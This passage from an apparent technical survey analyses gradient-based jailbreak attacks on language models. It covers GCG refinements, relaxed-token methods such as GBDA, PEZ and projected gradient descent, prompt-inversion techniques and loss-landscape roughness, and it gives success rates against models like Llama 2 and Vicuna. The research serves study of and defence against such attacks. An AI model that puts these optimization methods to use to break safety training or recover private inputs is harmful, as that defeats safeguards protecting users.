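The altered gradient is no longer the derivative of the loss, yet it picks better swaps. A likely reason is that the full gradient is a sum over all routes through the network, and a route through $k$ modules contributes a product of $k$ local slopes, each valid only for small changes. Halving the module's part of the gradient in every block multiplies that route's contribution by $0.5^k$, so a route through five modules keeps only about 3% of its original weight. The altered gradient therefore comes mostly from routes with few nonlinear steps,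 where slopes stay valid over larger changes.

Li and colleagues' explanation is that the suffix affects the loss mainly through the skip connections. They tested this by copying the vectors of an altered prompt into either the skip connection or the module branch, and the skip connection had a much larger effect. But this test is lenient, because at any block the skip connection carries everything the earlier modules have computed, while the module adds only its own contribution.

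A second change replaced the gradient at one token position in a middle layer with the difference between the vector at the start of the attack and the current vector, rescaled to the gradient's length. This difference comes from token swaps the attack had already made, so it reflects full jumps rather than infinitesimal ones. The share of exact matches rose from 54% to 70%, but replacing the gradient at every position in the layer reduced it to 44%. With both changes, the attack reached 87% in about three minutes per suffix on one graphics card, while GCG with its original settings reached 60% in 85 minutes.

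### How well the score ranks the shortlist

Higher success rates are only indirect evidence that the estimates were poor. The 2026 version of *Faster-GCG* directly compares the predicted ranking of candidates with their true ranking. Li and colleagues optimized a single-token suffix for 100 steps. At each step, they took the 64 tokens with the best gradient scores and computed the actual loss of each. They recorded both rankings every tenth step, which gave 640 pairs of ranks.

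The measure of agreement was the concordance correlation coefficient, which is 1 if two sets of numbers are identical, 0 if they are unrelated and −1 if one reverses the other. For two rankings of the same 64 tokens, it equals the ordinary rank correlation. The result was 0.044. Ten independent lists of 64 tokens in random order would typically give a value within about 0.04 of zero, so 0.044 is hard to distinguish from no relationship.

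The test is small, with 640 pairs from a single run, and the description omits the model's name. The ten lists also may not be independent. With a one-token suffix and all 64 candidates tested, the current token determines the next one, so the search can enter a loop and record the same few lists repeatedly.

More importantly, the test covers only the 64 candidates that the gradient had already ranked above almost every other token. They would be the top 0.2% of a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens. Their scores lie close together, so even moderate errors can change their order. Similarly, height may be a poor guide to who plays best among professional basketball players, although being tall helps a great deal in becoming one.

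A shortlist of tokens chosen by gradient can be useful even if the predicted and true loss changes are almost uncorrelated within it. As a rough illustration, suppose the two follow a joint normal distribution, with a correlation of 0.16 over the whole vocabulary. Among the top 0.2% of tokens by prediction, the spread of the predictions is about a quarter of what it is over the whole vocabulary, and the correlation falls to about 0.044. But tokens from the best 1% of the vocabulary are still about three times as common in this shortlist as in the whole vocabulary. Real loss changes may not follow a normal distribution, so this example doesn't estimate how useful the gradient is in practice. To find out whether the shortlist is better than chance, researchers also have to test tokens from outside it.

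The value does support the narrower conclusion that the attacker learns little from a candidate's exact place in the shortlist. An experiment on Llama 2 in the same paper also supports this. When the attack chose its tests mainly from the top of the shortlist instead of at random, and skipped suffixes it had already tested, the average loss fell only from 0.350 to 0.347. GCG therefore seems to lose little by giving every candidate in the shortlist an equal chance.

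### Distance, direction or the current token

Researchers agree that the gradient scores are inaccurate, but have proposed different explanations and corrections.

*Faster-GCG* attributes the error to distance. A predicted change is the product of the gradient's length, the distance to the candidate and the cosine of the angle between the step and the gradient. Ranking by score therefore tends to select distant tokens, for which the bound on the error is also largest. Li and colleagues correct for this by adding a penalty in proportion to distance:

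$$
\text{score}(i) = g_t\cdot e_i + \lambda\,\lVert e_i - e_c\rVert .
$$

With λ set to 10, the agreement between predicted and true rankings rose from 0.044 to 0.285. This is good evidence that, within the shortlist, nearer tokens tended to do better than their scores implied. It is weaker evidence about the gradient, because the shortlist was chosen by gradient score, which leaves little variation in that score but possibly a lot in distance. The test didn't include a ranking by distance alone, which might have done just as well.

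The penalty also helped in attacks. On Llama 2, with 64 tests per step and all else equal, it reduced the average loss from 0.347 to 0.268. The success rate, an average of harmfulness scores from two language-model judges, rose from 59.2% to 66.0%. A penalty three times as large lowered the success rate to 58.8%, so moving only to close neighbours isn't ideal.

Newer models show the same pattern, but the gains are modest. Across five models released between 2023 and February 2026, the complete method averaged 69.5%, compared with 65.8% for GCG with the same number of tests. On Qwen3.5-4B, the newest of the five, the difference was less than one point. The advantage also shrinks as the number of tests grows. With 512 tests per step on Llama 2, the average loss was 0.244 for the new method and 0.247 for GCG. Better scores reduce the computation needed, but they help little when an attacker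 can run enough exact tests.

Wu, Gao and colleagues (2024), in *GlitchMiner*, also attribute the estimate's errors to the distance between the old and new tokens, and their remedy is more drastic. They look for glitch tokens, which a model can't reliably repeat when asked to, often because they were rare in its training text. Their search tries to maximize the model's uncertainty about the next token rather than lower a target loss. At each step it applies the linear estimate only to the 32 tokens nearest to the current one, then computes the actual uncertainty for the best eight. When Wu and colleagues enlarged this neighbourhood, the search generally found fewer glitch tokens, and they concluded that the estimate had become less accurate.

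Another possible explanation is that glitch tokens often cluster in embedding space, as earlier work found. A search that has found one would then tend to find more by staying nearby, however accurate the linear estimate is. Starting from random tokens gave similar results on most models, but that doesn't rule this out, because the search may still find a cluster and then stay in it.

*TAO-Attack* (Xu, Li and colleagues, 2026) argues instead that the score mixes up direction and step size, so a distant token poorly aligned with the direction of steepest descent can outrank a nearer, well-aligned one. The method first shortlists the tokens with the best cosine similarity to that direction, ignoring distance, then samples from the shortlist, favouring candidates with a larger predicted drop in loss.

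The two diagnoses lead to different choices in the worked example. Add a third candidate, C, at (1, 6), and rank all three by the original score, by the score with a penalty of 2 per unit of distance, and by cosine:

| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Predicted change (lower is better) | −2.0 | −0.6 | −2.2 |
| With distance penalty (lower is better) | 2.0 | 0.8 | 10.0 |
| Cosine (higher is better) | 0.98 | 0.83 | 0.35 |
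| True change | +1.2 | −0.375 | +2.2 |

The original score ranks C first, although C is the worst of the three. Both corrections move it to last place. But the cosine still ranks A above B, because A lies in almost exactly the right direction and the cosine ignores that it is too far away. Choosing by direction therefore avoids sideways jumps but does not prevent overshooting. The theoretical analysis in *TAO-Attack* reflects this limit, since it assumes the same quadratic bound and its guarantee contains a term that grows with the squared length of the step.

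In their ablation, Xu and colleagues found that choosing swaps by direction raised the success rate from 55% to 65% and cut the average steps from 702 to 620. Changing only the sampling left the rate at 55%. A new loss that also penalizes refusals made a much bigger difference. Combined with the direction rule, and without the target wording used in the other runs, it raised the rate to 100%. Poorly chosen swaps were evidently not the only thing holding the attack back.

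The third explanation concerns which position to change. Li, Hao and colleagues (2024), in *Exploiting the Index Gradients for Optimization-Based Jailbreaking on Large Language Models*, followed GCG for 1,000 steps and looked at the gradient entry of each token it replaced. The swaps that gave the lowest loss usually replaced a token whose entry was positive. Their method, MAGIC, therefore changes only positions where the current token's entry is positive.

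This finding is more a sign that GCG uses only part of the linear estimate than a failure of the estimate itself. GCG ranks tokens by $g_t\cdot e_i$, which leaves out the current token's own entry. A large positive entry improves the predicted change of every swap at that position, but GCG picks positions at random. If the best swaps do tend to occur where this entry is positive, the estimate contains useful information about where to make a change, even if it ranks the shortlisted tokens poorly.

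Zero is a somewhat arbitrary cutoff, however. Adding the same vector to every embedding and subtracting it again before the first layer would leave the model's behaviour unchanged, but could turn a positive entry into a negative one. Only the differences between entries would stay the same, so comparing the full predicted change across positions would be a sounder rule.

MAGIC raised the success rate on the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 chat model from 54% to 74% and cut the average number of steps from 510 to 334. But it also replaces several tokens at once, roughly the square root of the number of eligible positions, so the comparison with GCG doesn't show how much of the gain came from choosing better positions.

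## Optimizing relaxed tokens and rounding them back to text

The linear estimate is inaccurate for token swaps because each swap changes the input too much. An attacker can avoid this problem by keeping the relaxation throughout the search. Each position in the suffix then holds fractional weights on many tokens, or a free vector, and the attacker adjusts these numbers in steps small enough for the gradient to be accurate. But the finished prompt must consist of tokens, so the attacker eventually has to replace each mixture or vector with a single token, usually the one with the largest weight or the nearest embedding. This replacement, called rounding, can undo all the progress made during the search.

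### How rounding raises the loss

Take one position and three tokens, A, B and C, with weights $a$, $b$ and $c$ that sum to 1. Suppose the target loss is

$$
5a + 5b + 3c - 18ab .
$$

| Input | Loss |
|---|---|
| A alone | 5.0 |
| B alone | 5.0 |
| C alone | 3.0 |
| Equal parts of all three | 2.3 |
| Half A, half B | 0.5 |

At equal weights, the derivatives are −1 for A, −1 for B and 3 for C. Small gradient steps therefore move weight from C to A and B, and the search ends at half A and half B, which has the lowest loss of any mixture. Rounding to either A or B raises the loss from 0.5 to 5.0, and the probability of the target string drops from 61% to less than 1%. C was the best single token, but the search removed its weight even though every gradient was correct.

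*Task-Aware Discretization of Differentiable Logic Gate Networks* (2026), which studies networks built from logic gates, separates two causes of such a loss. First, the best mixture may be better than any discrete choice. This accounts for the rise from 0.5 to 3.0 here, which no rounding rule can avoid. Second, the option with the largest weight may not be the best discrete choice, which adds the other 2.0.

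A language model could easily behave like this toy loss, because it was never trained on mixtures of tokens, and its output for a mixture of two tokens may not resemble its output for either one.

Free vectors optimized to low loss on one task can perform poorly on another. In *Hard Prompts Made Easy*, Wen, Jain and colleagues (2023) optimized prompts with CLIP, a model that scores how well a text matches an image. They then gave the prompts to Stable Diffusion, an image generator that uses the same text encoder, and compared the new images with the originals. On one image collection, the similarity score was 0.697 for prompts of eight real tokens but only 0.408 for eight free vectors. Free vectors can match any CLIP score that tokens can reach, so they were probably overfitted to that score.

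Rounding a whole suffix is more disruptive than rounding a single vector, because the search has tuned the vector at each position to all the others and rounding changes them all at once. If each of 20 positions had an independent 90% chance of surviving rounding, the whole suffix would survive only about 12% of the time.

Rounding does limited damage if the weights are already close to one-hot. *PEML* (2026) proves a bound of this kind for a different problem of choosing among discrete options. If the loss changes by at most $M$ times the distance moved, and the largest weight is at least $1-\varepsilon$, then rounding changes the loss by at most $2M\varepsilon$. For a suffix of $n$ positions, the same argument gives a bound of $2nM\varepsilon$. Most of the methods below try to make $\varepsilon$ small while keeping the loss low.

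Without such measures, rounding may simply return the original text. *Gradient Descent on Token Input Embeddings* describes an experiment on ModernBERT, a model that fills in blanks. The search adjusted the token vectors of a sentence about the animal that says "bark" to make the model's prediction match the one for "neigh". The loss fell almost to zero, but the vector for "bark" had moved only 0.8, while "neigh" was about 2.5 away. The nearest token to the vector was still "bark". In a second run, which started from random vectors, no position moved far enough to round to a different token either. On the small language model Llama-3.2-1B, the vectors did round to new tokens, but the tokens made no sense.

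Schwinn and colleagues' free-vector jailbreak attack succeeded at least once for nearly every request on the models they tested. *Adversarial Attack on Large Language Models using Exponentiated Gradient Descent* reports much lower success rates when the vectors from that attack are rounded to the nearest tokens after optimization: 6% on Llama 2 and at most 30% on four other models from 2023 and 2024. The two studies used different requests, judges and numbers of attempts, so the size of the drop is only approximate.

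### GBDA: sampling inputs that are almost tokens

Feeding the model nearly one-hot inputs from the start is one way to keep the search from relying on mixtures. *Gradient-based Adversarial Attacks against Text Transformers* (Guo, Sablayrolles et al., 2021) does this with the Gradient-based Distributional Attack (GBDA), which optimizes a table $\Theta$ with a row for each position and a column for each token. Softmax turns each row into probabilities, and drawing one token per row gives a real text.

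A random draw has no useful derivative, so GBDA replaces it with a smooth version called Gumbel-softmax. It adds random noise $g_{i,j}$ to each entry, divides by a temperature $T$ and applies softmax:

$$
\tilde{\pi}_{i,j} = \frac{\exp\big((\Theta_{i,j}+g_{i,j})/T\big)}{\sum_{v=1}^{V}\exp\big((\Theta_{i,v}+g_{i,v})/T\big)} .
$$

Suppose two tokens have entries of 1.0 and 0.5 after noise is added. At a temperature of 1, their weights are 0.62 and 0.38. At 0.1, they are 0.993 and 0.007, so the mixture is almost entirely the first token. The attack mixes the embeddings in these proportions, computes the loss and updates $\Theta$. Because the noise is new each time, the token that dominates the mixture varies from step to step.

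After the search, GBDA draws actual tokens from the probabilities. Guo and colleagues note that some of the resulting texts may fail even when the search has minimized its loss, so they keep drawing until one succeeds or they reach a limit. The method worked well against classifiers, for example cutting the accuracy of a news classifier based on the language model BERT from 95.1% to 2.5%.

Geisler, Wollschläger and colleagues (2024) point out in *Attacking Large Language Models with Projected Gradient Descent* that samples can be close to actual tokens even when the underlying probabilities aren't concentrated. If the most likely token has a probability of 0.7 at each of 20 positions, sampling produces the most likely suffix less than once in a thousand draws. This does little harm if many different texts succeed, as they do against a classifier with several wrong answers. It matters more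 if success depends on a particular combination of tokens.

In Geisler and colleagues' test on Vicuna-7B, which counted success by keywords, GBDA succeeded on 40% of requests after a minute on each, compared with 83% for GCG. GBDA has also failed on tests in which a working prompt was known to exist. The technique is still used, though. *GhostPrompt* (2026) optimizes the text half of an attack on image-and-text models with Gumbel-softmax, then takes the most probable token at each position.

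### PEZ: gradients at real tokens, updates to a continuous copy

Wen and colleagues' method, PEZ, computes the loss only on real text. It stores a free vector for each position and repeats three operations:

1. It replaces each free vector with the nearest token embedding.
2. It computes the loss and the gradient at these real tokens.
3. It applies the gradient to the free vectors, not to the tokens.

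The free vectors in PEZ accumulate steps that are individually too small to change the nearest token. Suppose two tokens lie at 0 and 1 on a line, and each gradient step at the first token is 0.2 to the right. A method that rounds its vector after every step returns to 0 each time. With PEZ, the free vector moves to 0.2, then 0.4, then 0.6, where the nearest token is the one at 1. Wen and colleagues took the idea from the training of networks with binary weights, where keeping a continuous copy of the weights had proved more accurate than rounding them after each step.

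PEZ has no rounding loss because it computes every loss on an actual prompt. But it has the same weakness as the linear estimate. In the example, all three steps used the slope at 0 and together caused a jump to 1. PEZ makes this jump without checking whether the loss falls, whereas GCG tests hundreds of swaps before making one.

Wen and colleagues also compared learned tokens with free vectors on text classification. With GPT-2 Large, PEZ prompts reached an accuracy of about 88% on film reviews, and free vectors reached 93%. On news articles with four training examples per topic, PEZ prompts reached 74%, free vectors 80%, and a template without a learned prompt 58%. PEZ found its tokens in a separate search, not by rounding the free vectors, so the gap reflects both the restriction to tokens and the quality of the search. Rounding a trained free-vector prompt directly does much worse, according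 to earlier work that Wen and colleagues cite.

Zou and colleagues found PEZ ineffective for jailbreaks in 2023, and *Optimizing Against Safety Representations* (2026) reports that it underperformed in new jailbreak tests.

### Projected gradient descent on token weights

Geisler and colleagues optimize the token weights directly. At each position, the weights must be at least 0 and sum to 1, and the set of weights that meet these conditions is called the simplex. A gradient step usually moves the weights outside the simplex. The attack then moves them to the nearest point in it, a step called projection, which is why the method is called projected gradient descent.

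In the three-token example, a step of 0.2 from equal weights gives 0.53 for A, 0.53 for B and −0.27 for C. The projection subtracts the same amount from every weight and sets negative results to zero, with the amount chosen so that the remaining weights sum to 1. This leaves 0.5, 0.5 and 0. Projection therefore tends to remove tokens entirely. On one prompt for the open model Falcon-7B-Instruct, it reduced the candidates from about 65,000 per position to about 10.

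A mixture of ten tokens can still be misleading, so the attack also controls how evenly the weights are spread, as measured by the Gini index, $1-\sum_i p_i^2$, where $p_i$ is the weight of token $i$. The index is 0 for a single token and 0.5 for an even mixture of two. A second projection adjusts the weights to bring the index closer to a chosen value.

In the example, weights of 0.8 and 0.2 on A and B have an index of 0.32 and a loss of 2.1. At 0.95 and 0.05, the loss is 4.1, which is worse than C's 3.0. A strict limit can therefore reveal during the optimization that A and B are poor choices, while the search may still be able to move to C.

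Because the limit may not solve the problem, the attack rounds the weights after every step, runs the model on the resulting suffix and records the loss. If it finds nothing better for a while, it restarts from the best rounded suffix so far, and at the end it returns the best one from the whole search. Geisler and colleagues report that the search can take many iterations, and that finding working tokens appears much harder than finding working mixtures of tokens.

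With one minute per request on Vicuna-7B, the method had a success rate of 87%, slightly above GCG's 83%. It ran about 28 iterations per second, compared with GCG's 0.3, because it tests one rounded suffix per iteration instead of hundreds. Adding the Gini limit lowered the average loss only from 0.085 to 0.078, a difference smaller than the standard errors. Geisler and colleagues attribute most of the improvement over GBDA to optimizing the weights directly. However, relaxation methods have since ranked low in comparisons at equal compute.

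Later work has kept the basic procedure. *REINFORCE Adversarial Attacks on Large Language Models* (2025) combines it with a different objective and still scores the rounded prompt at each step. Biswas, Nishino and colleagues (2025), in *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attack on Large Language Models*, replace the projection with exponentiated gradient descent. This multiplies each weight by a factor that depends on its derivative, then rescales the row:

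$$
p_i \leftarrow \frac{p_i\, e^{-\eta g_i}}{\sum_j p_j\, e^{-\eta g_j}} ,
$$

where $g_i$ is the derivative for token $i$ and $\eta$ sets the step size. The weights can't become negative, so they never leave the simplex. With $\eta = 0.5$, the three equal weights in the example become 0.47, 0.47 and 0.06. The update is different, but it leads towards the same bad mixture.

The earlier paper on this method, *Adversarial Attack on Large Language Models using Exponentiated Gradient Descent*, states that the rounding error was still large with Geisler and colleagues' entropy projection. It therefore adds an entropy term and a penalty equal to the negative logarithm of the largest weight at each position. Together, these terms made the largest weights considerably larger. The paper also proves that the basic update converges to a point where the gradient of the relaxed loss is zero, but the proof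 doesn't cover the rounded suffix or the variant used in the experiments.

With the same number of steps for each method, exponentiated gradient descent succeeded on 20.5% of requests on Llama 2, compared with 13.5% for GCG and 8.5% for projected gradient descent. The researchers had to write their own version of projected gradient descent, so it may not match the original. The median loss fell to nearly zero within 200 steps on all five models, even though most attacks on Llama 2 failed. Rounding may explain some of these failures, but a low loss guarantees only the opening words of a reply, and the attacks also had to satisfy two judges.

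### Making the weights sparser as the loss falls

A strict limit on mixtures from the start would bring back the problem of large jumps, while a loose limit would allow solutions that stop working when rounded to actual tokens. In *Efficient LLM Jailbreak via Adaptive Dense-to-sparse Constrained Optimization*, Hu, Yu and colleagues (2024) change the limit during the search. They found that rounding the optimized weights directly made the loss rise sharply, because the search usually ended with weight spread over many tokens.

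Their method counts how many tokens of the target string the model currently predicts wrongly. If the count is $w$, each position may keep about

$$
S = e^{w}
$$

tokens. With eleven wrong predictions, $S$ is nearly 60,000, more than the whole vocabulary of Llama 2, so there is no restriction. With three it is about 20, with one it is 2.7, and with none it is 1, which leaves a single token. When $S$ isn't a whole number, the method gives some positions one more token than others. At $S = 1.2$, for example, 4 of 20 positions keep two tokens and 16 keep one. The last mixtures therefore disappear a few at a time instead of all at once.

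An ablation compared this schedule with fixed limits. Success was measured after rounding:

| Tokens allowed per position | Vicuna-7B | Llama 2 7B |
|---|---|---|
| Always 1 | 63.1% | 29.0% |
| Always 2 | 98.8% | 62.3% |
| Always 3 | 98.5% | 0.0% |
| Adaptive | 99.8% | 96.2% |

On Llama 2, raising the limit from two tokens to three cut the success rate from 62.3% to zero. A limit of three probably gives the search enough freedom to settle on mixtures that fail after rounding, while a limit of one probably gives it too little freedom to move. Attacks on Vicuna succeeded with almost any limit above one, so results on an easily attacked model can hide how much rounding weakens an attack.

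Hu and colleagues also update the token weights directly, whereas GBDA computes them with softmax. Like saturated attention, a softmax is nearly flat where a weight is close to zero, so a good token that the search dropped early may never return. With direct updates, a token with zero weight can come back in a single step.

Individual gradients were still a poor guide. Removing momentum, which combines each gradient with those from earlier steps, lowered the success rate on Llama 2 from 96.2% to 4.0%. Hu and colleagues explain that the gradient at a single point may not help much when the weights have to be sparse.

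With slightly less computation than GCG, the method raised the success rate on Llama 2 from 53.8% to 96.2%. It was worse at making the model produce an exact string, succeeding 32.6% of the time compared with GCG's 41.3%. A combined attack, which runs GCG for up to 100 steps on the best relaxed result, reached 75.4% with two thirds of GCG's computation. So the relaxed search often got close to a working suffix, and testing real token swaps could then find one.

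The combined attack also succeeded on 26.5% of requests against Zephyr R2D2, a model trained to resist token attacks. GCG had scored zero on this model, at least partly because its search missed prompts that would have worked.

### Recovering prompts from images and model outputs

Some of the methods used to attack models are also used to recover prompts. In *Prompt Recovery for Image Generation Models*, Williams, Schwarzschild and colleagues (2024) took 100 prompts written for Stable Diffusion, generated ten images from each, and tried to recover a prompt from every image. They ran PEZ, GCG and a random search of token swaps for 3,000 steps each to maximize the CLIP score, then generated new images from the recovered prompts and compared them with the originals.

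PEZ did better than GCG, which did about as well as random search. On a measure of image difference where zero is ideal, PEZ scored 0.048. An ordinary captioning model, which doesn't search, scored 0.049, and PRISM, in which a language model repeatedly rewrites the prompt, scored 0.039.

This reverses the ranking for jailbreaks, but it doesn't show that PEZ was the better optimizer. GCG achieved a higher CLIP score, which both methods were trying to maximize, but that score was a poor proxy for the similarity of the final images. Williams and colleagues suggest that PEZ's prompts stayed closer to the subject of the image, and leave open why the methods rank so differently on the two tasks. PEZ's scores also swung widely during the search. Its average prompt scored much lower than the other methods' prompts, and only its best ones were competitive.

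Researchers can study rounding more directly when they recover text from a model's internal vectors, because the correct tokens are known. *Recovering Input Text from Hidden States* (Słowikowski and Majewski, 2026) reconstructs ten-token texts from the final-layer vectors of GPT-2. For each position in turn, the method optimizes a free vector, then runs the model on nearby tokens, nearest first, until one reproduces the known vector. *Prompt Inversion Attack against Collaborative Inference of Large Language Models* (2025) uses a penalty to keep the free vectors near real embeddings, then also selects tokens by running the model.

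With 2,000 optimization steps per position, Słowikowski and Majewski recovered about 84% of texts exactly when they considered the 2,000 nearest tokens, and 97.5% when they considered the nearest 10,000. Since 10,000 tokens is a fifth of GPT-2's vocabulary, the continuous search had narrowed the choice very little in the hardest cases. Some positions converged but still rounded to the wrong token. A single mistake corrupted the reconstruction at every later position, because the model processes each token in the context of those before it.

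In one study's comparison, an existing method that rounds and checks at every step recovered all of the texts and was about 27 times faster per token than the study's standard setting. Frequently testing real tokens worked better there than letting the continuous search converge first.

Relaxation can also work without access to internal vectors. *GPT, But Backwards* (Skapars, Manino and colleagues, 2025) recovered inputs from a model's output probabilities by optimizing softmax weights at all positions together. Its algorithm repeatedly shrinks the underlying scores towards zero, periodically resets the optimizer, and tests the rounded input at every step. On a model with 33 million parameters, it exactly recovered 79.5% of random inputs of one to ten tokens, about four times as many as the next-best method.

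Recovery rates fell steeply as inputs got longer, which the average doesn't show. Skapars and colleagues recovered 98.5% of five-token inputs but only 13.6% of ten-token inputs. On Qwen-2.5-3B, a larger model with a vocabulary three times the size, the rate fell from 42.4% at five tokens to zero at nine.

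## The size of the search space and the roughness of the loss over token sequences

With a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, there are $32{,}000^{20}$, or about $10^{90}$, possible suffixes of 20 tokens. An attacker who starts from one of them can reach about 640,000 others by changing a single token, and far more by changing several at once:

| Tokens changed | Suffixes within reach |
|---|---|
| 1 | 640,000 |
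| 2 | 195 billion |
| 3 | 37 million billion |
| 20 | about $10^{90}$ |

The 256,000 suffixes that GCG tests in a full run would cover only 40% of the neighbours of a single suffix.

An attacker can turn any 20-token suffix into any other by replacing at most 20 tokens, and GCG makes 500 replacements. The difficulty is knowing which replacements to make. More accurate gradients would help with that, but they wouldn't change the number of possible prompts or how the loss varies among them.

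### Why size alone doesn't make a search hard

Suppose one suffix in every 10,000 works. An attacker who tests suffixes at random then needs 10,000 tests on average, whether the whole space contains a billion suffixes or $10^{90}$.

Now suppose that only one suffix works, but the loss is a sum of separate contributions, one from each position. The attacker can test all 32,000 tokens in the first position, keep the best, and do the same for each of the other positions. After 640,000 tests, the attacker has the best of all $10^{90}$ suffixes.

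The search is hopeless if working suffixes are rare and the attacker learns nothing about other suffixes from the loss on one. If only one suffix worked and all the rest had the same loss, the attacker could only guess, and would have to test half of the suffixes on average.

The target loss reflects partial progress, such as a rise in the target's probability from one in a million to one in a thousand, even though the model would almost always refuse in both cases. An attacker who could see only whether the model complied would miss this progress. Other searches can provide less feedback about partial progress. Cardoso and colleagues looked for text that activates a chosen direction inside a model. They compare the task to finding a needle in a haystack when the direction responds to only one token in the vocabulary.

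### Local optima and interacting tokens

Researchers often describe such search problems as landscapes. *Measuring the Evolvability Landscape to study Neutrality* (2007) defines a landscape by a set of candidate solutions, a rule for which candidates are neighbours, and a score for each candidate. For a GCG attack, the candidates are the suffixes, two suffixes are neighbours if they differ in one token, and the score is the target loss. A suffix is a local optimum if no neighbour has a lower loss, so whether it is one depends on the moves the search allows as well as on the model.

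A harmless example with two positions shows how a search gets stuck. Suppose that the target string mentions the Statue of Liberty, and the two tokens that the attacker can change are currently "Los" and "Angeles". Only one replacement is available for each, and the losses (which are made up) are as follows:

| | Angeles | York |
|---|---|---|
| **Los** | 2.0 | 3.0 |
| **New** | 2.6 | 0.4 |

Changing only the first token of "Los Angeles" gives "New Angeles" and raises the loss by 0.6. Changing only the second gives "Los York" and raises it by 1.0. Changing both gives "New York", which lowers the loss by 1.6 and raises the probability of the target string from 14% to 67%. "Los Angeles" is therefore a local optimum under single swaps, although a much better prompt is two swaps away.

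The effects of the two swaps don't add up, because the tokens interact. If they did add up, changing both tokens would raise the loss by 1.6 instead of lowering it by 1.6. The size of the interaction is the difference between the actual effect and the sum:

$$
\begin{aligned}
I &= \mathcal{L}(\text{New York}) - \mathcal{L}(\text{New Angeles}) - \mathcal{L}(\text{Los York}) + \mathcal{L}(\text{Los Angeles}) \\
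&= 0.4 - 2.6 - 3.0 + 2.0 = -3.2 .
\end{aligned}
$$

The linear estimate for a double swap is the sum of the estimates for the two single swaps, so it has no term for their interaction. Even with perfectly accurate scores for the single swaps (+0.6 and +1.0), the attacker would have no hint that the pair was worth trying. The attacker could test pairs directly, but a 20-token suffix has 195 billion possible double swaps. Testing them all at 512 per step would take 380 million steps.

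A search that accepts only improvements would stay at "Los Angeles". GCG can leave because it also accepts swaps that raise the loss. In this example, it would go to "New Angeles" and then to "New York". But with 640,000 swaps available instead of two, some other swap would probably raise the loss by less than 0.6, and GCG would choose that one if it happened to test both. It could also undo a swap on the next step.

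### How interaction makes a landscape rough

A landscape is rough if the loss changes abruptly and unpredictably between neighbours. To measure this, researchers can start at a random suffix, make one random swap after another, and record the loss each time. *Augmenting Biological Fitness Prediction Benchmarks with Landscapes Features from GraphFLA* (2025) applies the method to biological sequences, where each step is a mutation. If $\mathcal{L}_t$ is the loss after $t$ swaps and $\bar{\mathcal{L}}$ is the average, the correlation between losses $k$ swaps apart is

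$$
\rho(k) = \frac{\mathbb{E}\big[(\mathcal{L}_t - \bar{\mathcal{L}})(\mathcal{L}_{t+k} - \bar{\mathcal{L}})\big]}{\operatorname{Var}(\mathcal{L}_t)} .
$$

If $\rho(1)$ is close to 1, neighbours have similar losses and the landscape is smooth. The loss of a suffix is no guide to its neighbours' losses when $\rho(1)$ is close to 0. The correlation length, $-1/\ln\rho(1)$, converts this correlation into a number of swaps. If the correlation declines exponentially, it drops to about 37% after that many swaps.

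Hintze (2025), in *Characterizing Fitness Landscape Structures in Prompt Engineering*, draws on a model from theoretical biology that connects roughness with interaction. In this model, called the NK model, the score is a sum of $N$ random contributions, one per position. Each contribution depends on the token at its own position and on $K$ others. A swap redraws $K+1$ of the contributions on average and leaves the rest alone, so $\rho(1) = 1 - (K+1)/N$. For a suffix of 20 tokens:

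| Tokens that each contribution depends on | Correlation between neighbours | Correlation length (swaps) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.95 | 19.5 |
| 5 | 0.75 | 3.5 |
| 10 | 0.50 | 1.4 |
| 20 | 0 | 0 |

If each contribution depends only on its own token, the landscape has a single local optimum (barring ties), which is also the best suffix overall. If each depends on all 20 tokens, the search space is the same size, but swapping any token redraws the whole loss at random. A suffix is a local optimum if its loss is lower than that of all 640,000 neighbours. The chance of this is about one in 640,000, so there are roughly $10^{84}$ local optima. Moving from neighbour to neighbour would then work no better than testing the same number of random suffixes.

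A language model's loss isn't a sum of random numbers, so the NK model can't predict how rough it is. A high average correlation along a random walk wouldn't prove that the search is easy. If the loss hardly varies over most of the space and working suffixes lie in a few narrow regions of low loss, the walk will almost never enter those regions, and the average will mostly reflect the rest of the space.

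### Measurements over whole phrasings

Hintze measured the correlation for whole instructions rather than for tokens. A Llama 3.2 model had to spot errors in short statements, such as one that attributes the Great Wall of China to the wrong dynasty. The distance between two prompts was the cosine distance between vectors that represent their meaning, which is 0 if the vectors point in the same direction.

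One set contained 1,024 prompts made from a single template, one for each combination of ten types of error to look for. In this set, the correlation declined steadily with distance. An algorithm generated a second set of 1,000 prompts to be as varied as possible. In that set, the correlation was low for the closest pairs, peaked at a distance of about 0.3 and then fell. The same task looked smooth or rough depending on which prompts Hintze sampled.

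"Smooth" refers only to the steady decline in the first set, however. The correlation was weak, staying below 0.2 even for the closest pairs. Most of these prompts had an accuracy near 0.5, and a second language model judged the answers, so scoring errors could hide much of the real correlation.

Hintze also took random walks from the 50 worst prompts in each set, limiting the length of each step. In the template set, steps of at most 0.063 were enough to raise the best accuracy found from 0.458 to 0.61. In the varied set, the best accuracy stayed around 0.086 until the limit reached 0.4 to 0.5, and then rose to 0.54. Hintze concludes that small changes can't escape the local optima of a rough landscape. But no two prompts in the varied set were closer together than 0.102, and a walk stopped if it had no prompt within reach, so many of the walks with a low limit probably couldn't move at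 all, even if the landscape was smooth.

Roughness also varies from task to task. In *SAGE*, Zhu, Smyth and colleagues (2026) analysed 239 instructions that came up while they optimized prompts for DeepSeek-V3.1. They fitted a curve in which the correlation between two instructions' accuracies declines exponentially with the distance between them. At a distance of 0.3, the fitted correlation was 0.18 for turning descriptions of financial formulas into executable expressions, 0.19 for carrying out tasks in simulated apps, and 0.64 for classifying financial terms. Roughness didn't determine which search method did best, since different methods did best on the two rough tasks, though by a point or less.

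Neither study measured the effect of changing one token. Zhu and colleagues point out that the methods they consider search among coherent instructions, where similar meanings tend to bring similar results, rather than among raw token sequences. A GCG suffix usually has no clear meaning to preserve. The curve Zhu and colleagues use also has a term for the differences that remain between almost identical prompts, which they treat as measurement noise. If changing one token made the accuracy jump, that term would include the jump, so it wouldn't count as roughness.

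### Replacing single tokens in optimized prompts

Melamed and colleagues tested the effect of single tokens in garbled prompts that they had optimized to imitate ordinary ones. The garbled prompts often contained a few words related to the original prompt among many that looked like nonsense. To check whether the related words produced the effect and the rest were filler, they replaced each of the first six tokens in turn with a placeholder for unknown text and measured how much the model's output probabilities changed. They did the same with the ordinary prompts.

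Replacing tokens generally changed the output more in the optimized prompts than in the ordinary ones. In Pythia, Vicuna and Phi-2, almost every token of an optimized prompt affected the output. Ordinary language is redundant enough that a reader can usually understand a sentence with a word missing. The optimized prompts seem to be less redundant, so a prompt that works well may have many neighbours that work much less well.

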